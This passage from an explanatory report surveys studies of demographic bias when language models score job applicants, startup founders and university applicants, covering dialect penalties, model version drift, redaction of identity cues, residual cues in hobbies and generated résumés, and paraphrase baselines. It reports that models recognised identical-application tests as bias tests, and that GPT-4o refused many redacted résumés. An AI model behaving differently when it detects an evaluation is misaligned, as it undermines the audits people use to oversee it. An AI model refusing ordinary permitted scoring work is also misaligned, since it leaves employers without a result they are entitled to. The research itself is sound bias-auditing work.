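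A second experiment varied dialect instead of names. Törnberg wrote 15 self-introductions and 20 messages in both standard American English and African American Vernacular English, keeping the content the same. All 19 models judged the dialect versions less professional, by 77 points on average, and less likely to come from an educated speaker, by 69 points. They also rated the speaker as less hireable, by 31 points. This hiring penalty is about ten times the advantage that Black names brought.

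Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to test for, lower hiring scores for minority names, and left less visible biases alone. This fits the results, but the experiment did not test it. Some of the measured dialect effect may also come from models marking down any casual introduction. Features such as "gon'" and a dropped final "g" are informal as well as characteristic of the dialect, and the experiment had no informal version in standard grammar for comparison. An applicant who speaks this way would still get the lower rating, whatever the reason.

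### Startup founders

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked models to act as a venture capitalist, decide whether to fund a startup and name an amount in euros. The main pitch described an AI tool for learning languages, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names suggested men and women from six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The university was Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, or a less prestigious one in the same country. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

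Founders from elite universities got more money in all sixteen runs of the main pitch, by 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations of the amounts offered (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large). Education is a qualification, so some premium may be justified. Women also got more than men in all sixteen runs, by 0.07 to 0.54 standard deviations. When six models evaluated six different pitches in October 2026, women had a clear advantage in 35 of the 36 combinations.

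The effects of origin are less certain. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered more to founders from each of the other five groups than to White Americans, with the largest advantages for French names (0.30) and Roma names (0.24). A year later, the French advantage had disappeared, and only Roma names still had a clear one (0.17). But each group had only three names per gender. GPT-4o generated the names, and Facchini ran no manipulation check on them. In 13 of the 16 runs, leaving out a single name reversed the direction of at least one small origin effect.

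Human investors may also favour women. For *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2025) sent 80,000 emails about fictitious startups to 28,000 investors, and women founders got 9% more interested replies than men. A preference for women's names in this setting therefore does not necessarily come from how developers train models.

### What an average can hide

Botelho and Wang (2026), in *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, also gave GPT models identical startup pitches under different founders' names and collected 26,000 evaluations. The models did not systematically give minority founders lower scores. They ranked women and minority founders last less often, but did not choose them as winners more often.

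A group's average rank can improve without its members winning more often. Suppose, for example, that a model ranks five equally good pitches, so that without bias each founder has a 20% chance of each place and an average rank of 3. If the model instead places minority founders fourth 32% of the time and last 8% of the time, leaving their chances of the top three places unchanged, their average rank improves to 2.88. Comparing average ranks would show a small advantage for minority founders, but they would gain nothing if only the winner gets funding.

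The average rank can also stay at 3 while the founder wins less often, for example if the chances of finishing first through fifth become 14%, 26%, 20%, 26% and 14%. A test of a hiring system therefore needs to measure the part of the ranking where the employer makes the decision. That is the top for a job with one vacancy, and it may be the middle for a first screening.

Botelho and Wang call the pattern "symbolic compliance", meaning that models suppress overt discrimination without changing how they evaluate people. In further experiments, they gave GPT a pitch along with a simulated biased opinion from someone else. GPT corrected for the opinion more readily when the bias was explicitly about identity than when it was phrased as a neutral business criticism, and even then the correction was limited. This fits their theory, but a business criticism might also be true, so a fair evaluator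 who can't tell that prejudice lies behind it has some reason to take it seriously.

### Why the results point in different directions

Gao and colleagues attribute their reversal to model generation. They say early models reproduced pro-White patterns in their training text, post-training then made later models favour Black names, and better post-training is now bringing models back towards equality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation well. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap in 2026. The applicants and prompt stayed the same, so the change of model is the obvious cause.

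But one model is weak evidence for a claim about the whole 2023 generation, and other experiments with models of that period found the opposite. GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants in Texas. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 real résumés. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. The newest models don't look neutral on gender either. In Facchini's October 2026 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both released that September, favoured women founders by 0.50 and 0.47 standard deviations, among the largest effects in the experiment.

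There is better evidence that the question affects the result, because some researchers changed the question while keeping the models and names the same. Most of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested rated women as better qualified and hired them more often, but recommended lower pay for them. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. Similarly, the models Törnberg tested rated people with Black names as more hireable but less self-disciplined. Requests for advice can produce a different result again. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people in 42 prompts, on matters such as negotiating to buy a car. The advice generally disadvantaged people with minority or women's names, and was worst for those with Black women's names.

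Post-training remains a plausible cause of the preference for women and minority applicants, but the best test of it so far found a different effect, on age. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open-weight models before and after post-training, asking each to choose between two applicants for the same job. Post-training made the models better at choosing the applicant whose skills and experience matched the job. It also shifted their choices against applicants over 45 by 3.6 percentage points, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Post-training can therefore introduce a demographic preference that developers presumably didn't want.

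### Scoring alone and choosing between candidates

A model may also treat people differently depending on whether it assesses them individually or together. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this with 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants got 0.09 points more than White ones. When the models ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White ones. Both effects are tiny, but they are in opposite directions. Rozado (2026) likewise reports a disparity when models chose between candidates but not when they evaluated résumés individually.

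Lukk argues that such differences in format can explain why earlier audits disagreed. Format can't be the whole explanation, because audits with the same format disagree too. Of the six earlier studies Lukk lists that had models judge one person at a time, two found that models favoured women or minorities and four found the reverse.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They tested five models from 2026 on applications that differed only in the name, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half of Lukk's figure. The difference in the hiring rankings was close to zero, and the estimate was precise enough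 to rule out an effect as large as the one for Asian claimants. The estimates from the lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size.

Vohra and Ravikiran let the models give tied ranks, while earlier side-by-side tests forced a strict order. A model that has to rank identical applications without ties must find some way to separate them, and it may well use their order on the page. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 positions even with ties allowed, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect on the rankings.

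Small models given no other information show a much stronger preference for the option listed first. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) gave five of them a sentence with a blank and two first names to choose from. The odds of choosing the name listed first were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. All five models leaned towards women's names, but the preference for White names was weak and was reversed in two of them. An employer who asks a model to choose between applicants should at least run each comparison in both orders.

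Models may also recognise that they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names associated with different races, the models tied them every time. They also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models were especially careful about race. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality, and never when they had seen only one application. Recognition could therefore distort side-by-side tests with identical applications, but it is less likely to explain the results of tests that show one applicant at a time.

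Vohra and Ravikiran turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and Gao and colleagues suppressed it in the GPT-5 models. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of the hiring test on two models with reasoning on, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. Two models are too few to be sure, but employers who leave reasoning on may see smaller effects than those in these experiments.

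### How long a result stays valid

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit, and accepts the result for up to a year. Within a year of Facchini's September 2025 test, three of its four models were no longer available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

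The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same name, which included a date to mark it as a fixed version. Facchini sent it the same prompts as before. The nine measured effects of gender, origin and university differed between the two years when tested together (p = .005). The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and was 0.38 in a repeat five weeks later. But no single effect changed significantly once Facchini corrected for the number of tests and allowed for differences between individual names. The 2025 records also don't show which model actually answered, so the cause of the change is unknown.

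Replacing a model with its successor made a larger difference. Each row of the table below compares an older model with the one its provider offered in September 2026. The money gap is the average amount offered to founders from elite universities minus the average offered to other founders, counting a refusal as zero. The women's advantage is measured in standard deviations.

| Provider | Older model and successor | Money gap (euros) | Women's advantage |
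|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.19 → 0.54 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

A repeat audit of DeepSeek could miss a growing disparity if it measured only the amounts awarded. Among founders who received funding, the gap in amounts fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros, but the gap in the share of founders who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. For Mistral, the elite advantage shrank in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the newer model's offers varied much less. Auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two models if they each reported only one of these measures.

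Over five weeks between September and October 2026, the elite advantage with Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model's name stayed the same. Facchini ran each test only once on each date, so the rise could be due to a change by the provider or ordinary variation between runs. An auditor would need several repeats close together to tell the two apart.

No experiment has established how long a result remains valid. The direction of the elite and gender effects lasted through every run, so an old audit may still be a reasonable guide to which founders a provider's models favour in this task, but it is a poor guide to how strongly they favour them. Facchini recommends recording which model gave each answer and testing again whenever the provider announces a change, though the notice may be short. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before retiring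 a generally available model, but each gave three months for the model in this experiment. From 8 October 2026, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its changelog. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this problem, because the model changes only when the employer replaces it.

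## What removing identity cues changes, and what it leaves in the text

An employer who can't be sure how the current version of a model treats names can remove them before the model scores anything, so that its preferences among names can't affect the scores. Researchers have tried this with résumés, university applications and choices between two people. Some of their results depend on how the models behave, while others follow from the design of the experiment and would have been the same with any model.

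### Redacting the name on a Japanese résumé

The Japanese study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to convert 60 real American résumés into the *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under twelve men's and twelve women's first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored it from 1 to 10 for a high-status job (finance manager or doctor) and a lower-status one (secretary or nurse). The versions with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average.

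The researchers then tried two remedies. When they told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, women still had an advantage of 0.137 points, and the reduction could easily be due to chance. They also used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that finds personal details in a text, to replace every name with a placeholder. In that comparison, the women's advantage was 0.139 points with names, and redaction cut it by 0.135 points.

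The study's design all but guaranteed this result, which the researchers call the clearest evidence to date of how the bias works. The two versions of a résumé differed only in the first name, so replacing it with a placeholder makes the man's and woman's prompts identical. Any remaining difference is noise between two runs of the same prompt, as the researchers point out. In the notation used earlier, the cue effect becomes S(x, 0) − S(x, 0), which is zero for every model. The 0.135 is therefore a second estimate of the 0.139, with some noise added.

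The researchers set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word every time and should make its answers repeatable. Even so, the two scores matched in only 83% of the redacted pairs. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.572 points across all pairs, so in the 17% that did not match, the two scores typically differed by about 1.4 points. Over a few thousand pairs, this noise averages out to roughly 0.01 points, which is negligible. For a single applicant, though, scoring the same résumé again will occasionally change the result by far more than the average effect of a name.

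The estimated shift in marks from redaction was only 0.004 points, so redaction did not change everyone's marks, as it could have if, for instance, a placeholder had made a résumé look unfinished. If the researchers coded their regression in the usual way, this figure describes the men's versions, so redaction would have closed the gap by removing the women's bonus while leaving the men's marks almost unchanged.

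GPT-4o was the exception, refusing to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, so the redaction results come from the other four models. The researchers attribute the refusals to a conflict between the placeholder, which labels the candidate as a private person, and GPT-4o's safety filter. GPT-4o did score the anonymised Indian and British interviews, so not every placeholder causes refusals, and a candidate number might have avoided them. An employer should check for refusals before relying on redaction, especially if the hiring software treats a missing score as a low one. Missing scores can also distort an average, as they may have with Mixtral 8x7B in Texas.

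### Removing one cue of two

Most applications signal identity in several places, and removing only some of these cues is a more informative experiment. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute (an American think tank), Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people in 24 situations. Being chosen was good for the person in half of the situations (a promotion, a mortgage, a university place) and bad in the other half (a layoff, an eviction, deportation). The two people's documents differed in content, so Rozado presented each pair twice, swapping the identities the second time. A field at the top stated each person's gender, and the name matched it.

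When being chosen was good, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. With the gender field deleted but the names left in, they still picked her 54.1% of the time. Deleting the field therefore removed about a third of the women's lead over an even split (2.3 of 6.4 points), and the names presumably account for the rest. When being chosen was bad, the models split almost evenly, picking the man 51.3% of the time.

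The models had chosen White candidates very slightly less often than others for good outcomes. Deleting the ethnicity field was enough to remove this difference, even though the names stayed. Models may not act on ethnic names in choices of this kind, or these names may have conveyed little about ethnicity. Rozado drew them from the 200 most common names for each group, and Black and White Americans share many common names, whereas the Texas study used the most distinctive names it could find.

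The order in which the two people appeared mattered more than either characteristic. For good outcomes, the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time, but the effect was much weaker or absent for bad outcomes. Redacting identity cues would not change this order effect.

### Four versions of every document

Deleting a field is easy. A university application is harder to redact, because the applicant's gender may appear in three letters of recommendation, several essays and a résumé. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and produced four versions of each document: original, male, female and neutral. The procedure was:

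1. GPT-5 mini copies the document and puts a marker around each sign of the applicant's gender. The marker holds the original wording and its neutral, male and female equivalents, so "her" comes with "their", "his" and "her". An Eagle Scout award gets the Girl Scout Gold Award as its counterpart. The model marks names separately, including those inside email addresses and social media handles.
2. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, looks for signs that the first one missed. A program also checks that putting the original wordings back restores the document exactly, since a language model that copies an essay may correct its grammar along the way.
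3. GPT-5 mini repairs any faults and the checks run again, until nearly every document passes. The researchers review the rest by hand.
4. A program fills in each template four times. The male and female versions get the name of a past applicant of that gender from the same country, and the neutral version gets "FIRSTNAME LASTNAME".

The model was also told not to change the gender of other people in the text, such as a recommender or a parent, or careers and interests that are merely more common in one gender, such as nursing, engineering and ballet. The neutral version of a nurse's application therefore still describes a nurse. This is sensible, because nursing experience may be a reason to admit someone, but it means the text is neutral only with respect to the cues the model was told to change.

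Isley and colleagues prove that completely redacting the listed cues makes the cue effect zero under any scoring system, for the same reason as in the Japanese study. A zero therefore shows that the editing worked, but not that the model would treat men and women alike if it could tell them apart in some other way.

A model can often still predict an applicant's gender from redacted text. Isley and colleagues trained a statistical model to do this using embeddings of applicants' documents. Given a random man and a random woman, it ranked them correctly 99.6% of the time with the original text and 81.2% of the time with the redacted text. In the Texas applications, redaction hid even less about gender from the larger of the two embedding models.

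### A biased scorer that passes every name test

Isley and colleagues also examined what such traces can do. They took the admissions office's real scores, which run from 4 to 20, and made them unfair by adding about *b* points to each man's score and subtracting about *b* from each woman's. They then trained statistical models to predict these altered scores from the applications. Their mathematics implies that an accurate model trained on the redacted text would predict

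predicted score = score that the text deserves + *b* × (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the probability that an applicant with this redacted text is a man. Suppose that *b* is 1 and that two applicants are equally strong, but one application has a *p* of 0.7, perhaps because it describes an engineering career, and the other has a *p* of 0.3. The first gains 0.4 points and the second loses 0.4. The model has never seen a name, and changing the names in the original documents would make no difference to it. It still marks women down on average, along with any man whose application resembles a typical woman's.

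The researchers compared redaction with a rubric that keeps only the information the admissions office has a reason to use. They worked with admissions staff to choose its 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, years of work in each sector and the strength of the recommendations. GPT-5 models filled in the rubric for each applicant. Models trained on the completed rubrics were almost unaffected by changes of name and gender, and they admitted more women and stronger students than models trained on redacted text. This advantage makes sense, since a list of relevant facts has less room for accidental traces of identity than twenty pages of prose. But a rubric takes a lot of expert time, and it can still be biased. If women do more public service and the past scores were unfair to women, a model trained on those scores may give public service too little weight.

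These models learned directly from one institution's biased scores. The formula doesn't apply to a general-purpose language model marking an interview, which wasn't trained this way. But such a model was trained on a great deal of text in which certain jobs and ways of speaking go with certain groups, and it could have learned similar penalties from that text. Measuring the size of any such penalties would take experiments other than a name test.

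### When anonymity hurts the applicants it should protect

Redaction can also remove something useful, as an experiment with French employers shows. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated a programme in which France's public employment service took identifying details out of résumés before passing them to employers. Employers chose whether to join, and the researchers then randomly assigned those who joined to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Minority candidates, meaning people from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods, were less likely to get an interview or a job when their résumés were anonymous.

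The researchers offer two compatible explanations. One is that employers who volunteered for the programme were probably already well disposed towards minority candidates, so there was little discrimination for anonymity to prevent. The other is that recruiters who know an applicant's background may read a weak point on the résumé more generously.

In an invented example, a recruiter marks résumés out of 10 and normally takes off 2 points for a year without work, but only 1 if the applicant comes from a suburb with few jobs. The recruiter is also mildly prejudiced and takes off half a point for a foreign name. An applicant with a foreign name, from such a suburb and with a year out of work, who would otherwise get 7, gets 5.5 with the name and address showing and 5 without them. The anonymous score is lower because removing these details saves the applicant the half-point penalty for the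 name but loses the 1-point allowance for the suburb.

The employers that discriminate most may have stayed out of the programme, and anonymity might have helped minority candidates there, so the result doesn't show that anonymous résumés always backfire. It does show that the effect of removing an identity cue depends on how the reader was using it. That matters for language models, because in most of the recent hiring tests they treated women's and minority names the same as others or slightly better. Where a model gives such names a small advantage, redaction removes it, as it did in Japan. Whether the advantage was fair is a separate question. Nobody designed it to offset hardship, and it goes to well-off applicants as readily as to poor ones.

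The admissions data contain a closer parallel to the French mechanism. When Isley and colleagues trained a model on the real scores, with no bias added, it rated the female versions of applications 0.67 points higher than the male ones. This was probably because the embeddings missed some things that admissions officers cared about and that women more often had, so the model used gender as a stand-in. The researchers tried to cancel the preference by averaging each applicant's scores as a man and as a woman. Averaging passes any name test, but it admitted substantially fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the rubric did. Giving the model fuller information about applicants' academic records and the rest of the rubric was a better remedy, and it made the preference practically vanish.

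### Hobbies and languages in Singapore

A résumé stripped of names, photographs and pronouns may well still list languages and hobbies. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these details in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, excluding any that required a particular language, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one nameless résumé for each. The résumés had small weaknesses so that their marks could go up as well as down.

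The researchers then added an "Additional Information" section to each résumé, listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders. A Malay applicant might play in a *kompang* drum ensemble and volunteer at a mosque. Building computers was used as a hobby to suggest a man, and baking pastries to suggest a woman. Each of the 100 plain résumés had five variations for each of the eight groups, which added 4,000 résumés to the set.

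Models asked to guess applicants' ethnicity and gender were nearly always right, with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. The F1 score combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.25 for four ethnicities and 0.5 for two genders. Thirty-two human volunteers did as well as the models, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

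Tan and colleagues tested which details revealed the applicants' identities by removing one type at a time and asking Gemini 3 Flash to guess again.

| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity (F1) | Gender (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
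| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity. When all the details are removed, the score falls below random guessing, probably because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, which would score 0.1. Gender is harder to guess from any one type of detail, and the score rises as more types are included.

The experiment doesn't establish that deleting the languages hides ethnicity, because the researchers always removed languages last, so the model never had to guess from the other details alone. Volunteering at a mosque or dancing Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian form, is presumably a strong hint by itself. The order also affects how much each detail appears to reveal about gender. Activities seem the most informative, raising the score by 0.300, but they were also the first gendered detail on the page, when the score had the most room to rise.

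### Do the details change who gets hired?

Eighteen models then judged the résumés in two ways. In one, they compared each résumé with the plain version for the same job, in both orders, and could declare a tie. If the added section had no effect, every group's win rate would be 50%. On average, the models' win rates were about 10 points away from 50%, and the best and worst groups were 6.5 points apart. So having an extra section seems to have mattered at least as much as which group's hobbies it listed.

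In the other test, the models marked each résumé alone from 1 to 100. A group made the shortlist for a job if any of its five résumés got the highest mark awarded for that job. If the added details made no difference, all 41 résumés would tie and every group would make every shortlist. The average group made the shortlist for only about 30% of the jobs. Most of this shortfall has little to do with discrimination, because losing a single point breaks a tie, and the Japanese results show that models sometimes change a mark even when the text stays the same. The gap between the best and worst groups, which averaged 6.3 points, is more relevant.

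Some gap between the highest and lowest of eight groups would appear by chance even if a model had no preferences, so the models' broad agreement on the order is stronger evidence of preference. Chinese men came first most often, with an average rank of 1.32 out of 8 in the comparisons and 2.25 in the shortlists. Résumés with Indian details ranked lowest in the comparisons, and those of Malay women ranked lowest in the shortlists. In the shortlists, men also ranked about one place above women in all four ethnic groups.

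Most recent name tests found the reverse for gender. The obvious explanation is that a hobby, unlike a name, might indicate ability. A screener could reasonably think that someone from the Robotics Club is good at solving problems, and prefer that applicant without considering gender.

Tan and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation but doubt that it is all of it, because the groups ranked in a similar order whether the job was in a field dominated by men, dominated by women or neither. That only partly supports their doubt, since a screener could take robotics as a sign of general ability in any job. Their stronger evidence comes from versions that differed only in the stated language, for jobs that did not require one. In all four models they tested, the version with the Chinese language won most often. But this preference may not reflect bias. About three-quarters of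 Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer may value an employee who speaks Mandarin to customers whether or not the advertisement mentions it.

The ethnic differences are some evidence of bias. The gender differences are weaker evidence, because no similar test separates the gender a hobby suggests from the skills it suggests. One such test would put the same hobbies under men's and women's names. If robotics helped both equally, the models would be rewarding the hobby rather than the gender it suggests. The sizes of the effects also apply only to these résumés, because the researchers deliberately filled them with stereotypes and few real applicants list four clues to their ethnicity in a row.

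If a job doesn't call for hobbies or languages, an employer can delete the section listing them without losing relevant information, and doing so removes the problem whichever explanation is right. Asking the model to explain its marks is no substitute, because in the Singapore tests this slightly increased the average gap between groups, though the effect varied from model to model.

### Cues that a model writes into a résumé

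Many applicants now have a language model write their résumé, which creates another source of residual cues. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, examined both the writing and the screening of résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt. The project's registered plan (Elass, 2024, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*) also included prompts that did not mention gender.

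After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender with 81% accuracy. The applicants were fictional and their genders were assigned at random, so the differences must have come from the models, whereas with real applicants they might only reflect the different careers of men and women. An employer who later redacts the name does not remove these differences. An applicant could probably avoid them by leaving name and gender out of the request to the model. Bot Mutiny reports that including specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences.

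A model writing a résumé can turn an identity cue into a false statement about qualifications, which can do more damage than a hint of gender. Walsh, writing for the University of California, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT using GPT-4o mini wrote nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under men's and women's names matched for popularity and ethnicity. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that the women's résumés described younger people with less experience, and that ChatGPT then gave its highest ratings to older men. A screener who never sees the name will still see the shorter career and mark it down, while appearing to judge only experience.

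Simple checks may miss differences of this kind. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. It counted agentic words, such as those for ambition and assertiveness, which earlier research associates with men, and communal words, such as those for warmth and cooperation, which earlier research associates with women. It found no broad difference between men's and women's résumés in these counts or in length. However, a classifier can combine hundreds of weak clues that no word list contains.

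A difference in wording does not always go with a disadvantage. *The Resume Paradox* (2023) compared the language of women and men in millions of American résumés and found that greater differences went with smaller pay gaps.

*Automating inequality?* also measured how the models scored men and women, and Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School summarises the screening results in comments collected in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). The models marked candidates down in occupations where their own gender is rare, so the average gap between men and women across all occupations was close to zero. In the most segregated occupations, the difference was about 2.7% of the score. Where women make up less than 10% of the workforce, a female candidate's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. Instructing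 the models to be neutral had almost no effect, as in Japan, and instructing them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

Carrasco Farré argues that this pattern explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It fits the Texas study, where women's names did slightly better in applications for teaching, a job that mostly women do. But it doesn't fit the Japanese study, where women's names had at least as large an advantage for finance managers and doctors as for nurses. The models, the language and the way of signalling gender differed between the two experiments, and Bot Mutiny notes that the *Automating inequality?* results changed with the model and with whether the prompt stated the gender or implied it by a name. Carrasco Farré's advice to audit each occupation separately is sound either way.

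### Dialect in interview transcripts

An editor can find most of the residual cues in a résumé, but in an interview transcript they can be in the grammar of any sentence, like "since two years" in the invented passage about the returns desk. Such cues may also matter more than the name, as African American Vernacular English did in Törnberg's experiment, though informality may explain some of its effect there.

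None of the redaction procedures described here would change a speaker's dialect. The Japanese filter searches for names, and the admissions procedure marks explicit signs of gender and deliberately leaves everything else unchanged. A transcript can therefore pass as anonymous while still containing a cue with a larger effect than any the editor removed. Transcription software may also turn a speaker's grammar into standard English, so two programs can produce transcripts of the same recording that give a model different amounts of dialect.

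An editor could go further and have a language model rewrite every answer in standard English. That would hide much of the dialect, but it would also change how clearly and fluently each person seems to speak, which is part of what an interview for a teaching job is meant to assess. The scores of people whose answers needed the most rewriting would change the most. If those scores rose, the researcher would have to work out how much of the rise came from hiding the dialect and how much from the other changes to the answers.

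## Comparing identity edits with neutral rewording

Rewriting a whole transcript in standard English changes much more than the dialect, but even a one-word edit changes the wording as well as the identity cue. Suppose a model gives the returns-desk interview a 4 under Priya Raman's name and a 3 under Oliver Bennett's. The model may be responding to gender or nationality, or its score may shift between 3 and 4 after any small edit, such as changing "kept a paper log" to "kept a log on paper". To tell these apart, a researcher needs a *rewording baseline*, the amount by which scores change when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning or identity cues.

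Few of the experiments described so far include a neutral rewording for comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that without this comparison a researcher can't attribute a changed answer to identity, and they re-analyse several bias tests to show how much difference it makes. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded by hand the sentences used in existing bias tests, keeping the meaning, to see whether the measured bias stayed the same.

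### Why an identity edit is a compound edit

A researcher can present a patient as female by changing the name, changing the pronouns or writing "female" at the top of the notes. Each edit also changes the wording, how common the words are and how they fit with the rest of the sentence. Causal inference researchers call this a compound treatment, because the change of interest comes with other changes. "The effect of gender" is not a single number if these edits change the score by different amounts.

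Yang and colleagues list three responses. A researcher can specify the edit so narrowly that only one version of it exists, make the edit in many ways and check that the effect is stable, or compare the edit with neutral ones. They choose the last, as follows:

1. Make the identity edit and count the share of tokens it changes. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.
2. Have another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original text while changing the same share of tokens. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. If it fails, the researchers generally keep the closest attempt that changes fewer tokens than the identity edit did.
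3. Give the original, the identity-modified version and the paraphrase to the model under test, and measure how far each edit moved its answer.
4. Test whether the identity edit moved the answers further, on average, than the paraphrase did.

One of the texts is a 58-token post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, describing the ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense."

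The matching in step 2 matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. In 6% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice on whether patients could look after themselves at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens. This rose to 14% of cases when paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens. Comparing an identity edit with a much larger or smaller paraphrase could therefore hide or exaggerate the effect of identity.

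### Flips, divergence and direction

The flip rate counts only changed decisions. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes", so the drop does not count as a flip.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) does register the shift. Write P for the model's probabilities before the edit, Q for those after it and M for the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

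where each sum runs over the possible answers. Here P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10). The two sums come to 0.024 and 0.018, so the JSD is 0.021. It would be 0 if nothing had changed and 1 if the model had gone from certain "yes" to certain "no".

Neither measure records direction. For that, it helps to convert probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.73, a change of −1.21. Now take two invented models that each judge two texts about men, before and after a swap to female:

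| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", first text | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.95 → 0.85 |
| Probability of "yes", second text | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Flip rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average JSD | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Average change in log-odds | −1.21 | 0 |

Model 1 marks women down and Model 2 merely wobbles, but only the last row distinguishes them.

Real collections include texts about both men and women, so the swaps go both ways. Yang and colleagues handle this with a regression. They set *d* to +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and subtract the paraphrase's log-odds from the swapped text's log-odds to get a difference Δ. They then fit

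Δ = β × *d* + error

In this simple case, the estimate of β is the average of *d* × Δ. A β of −0.5 means that making a text female rather than male lowers the log-odds by 0.5.

### What survived the comparison

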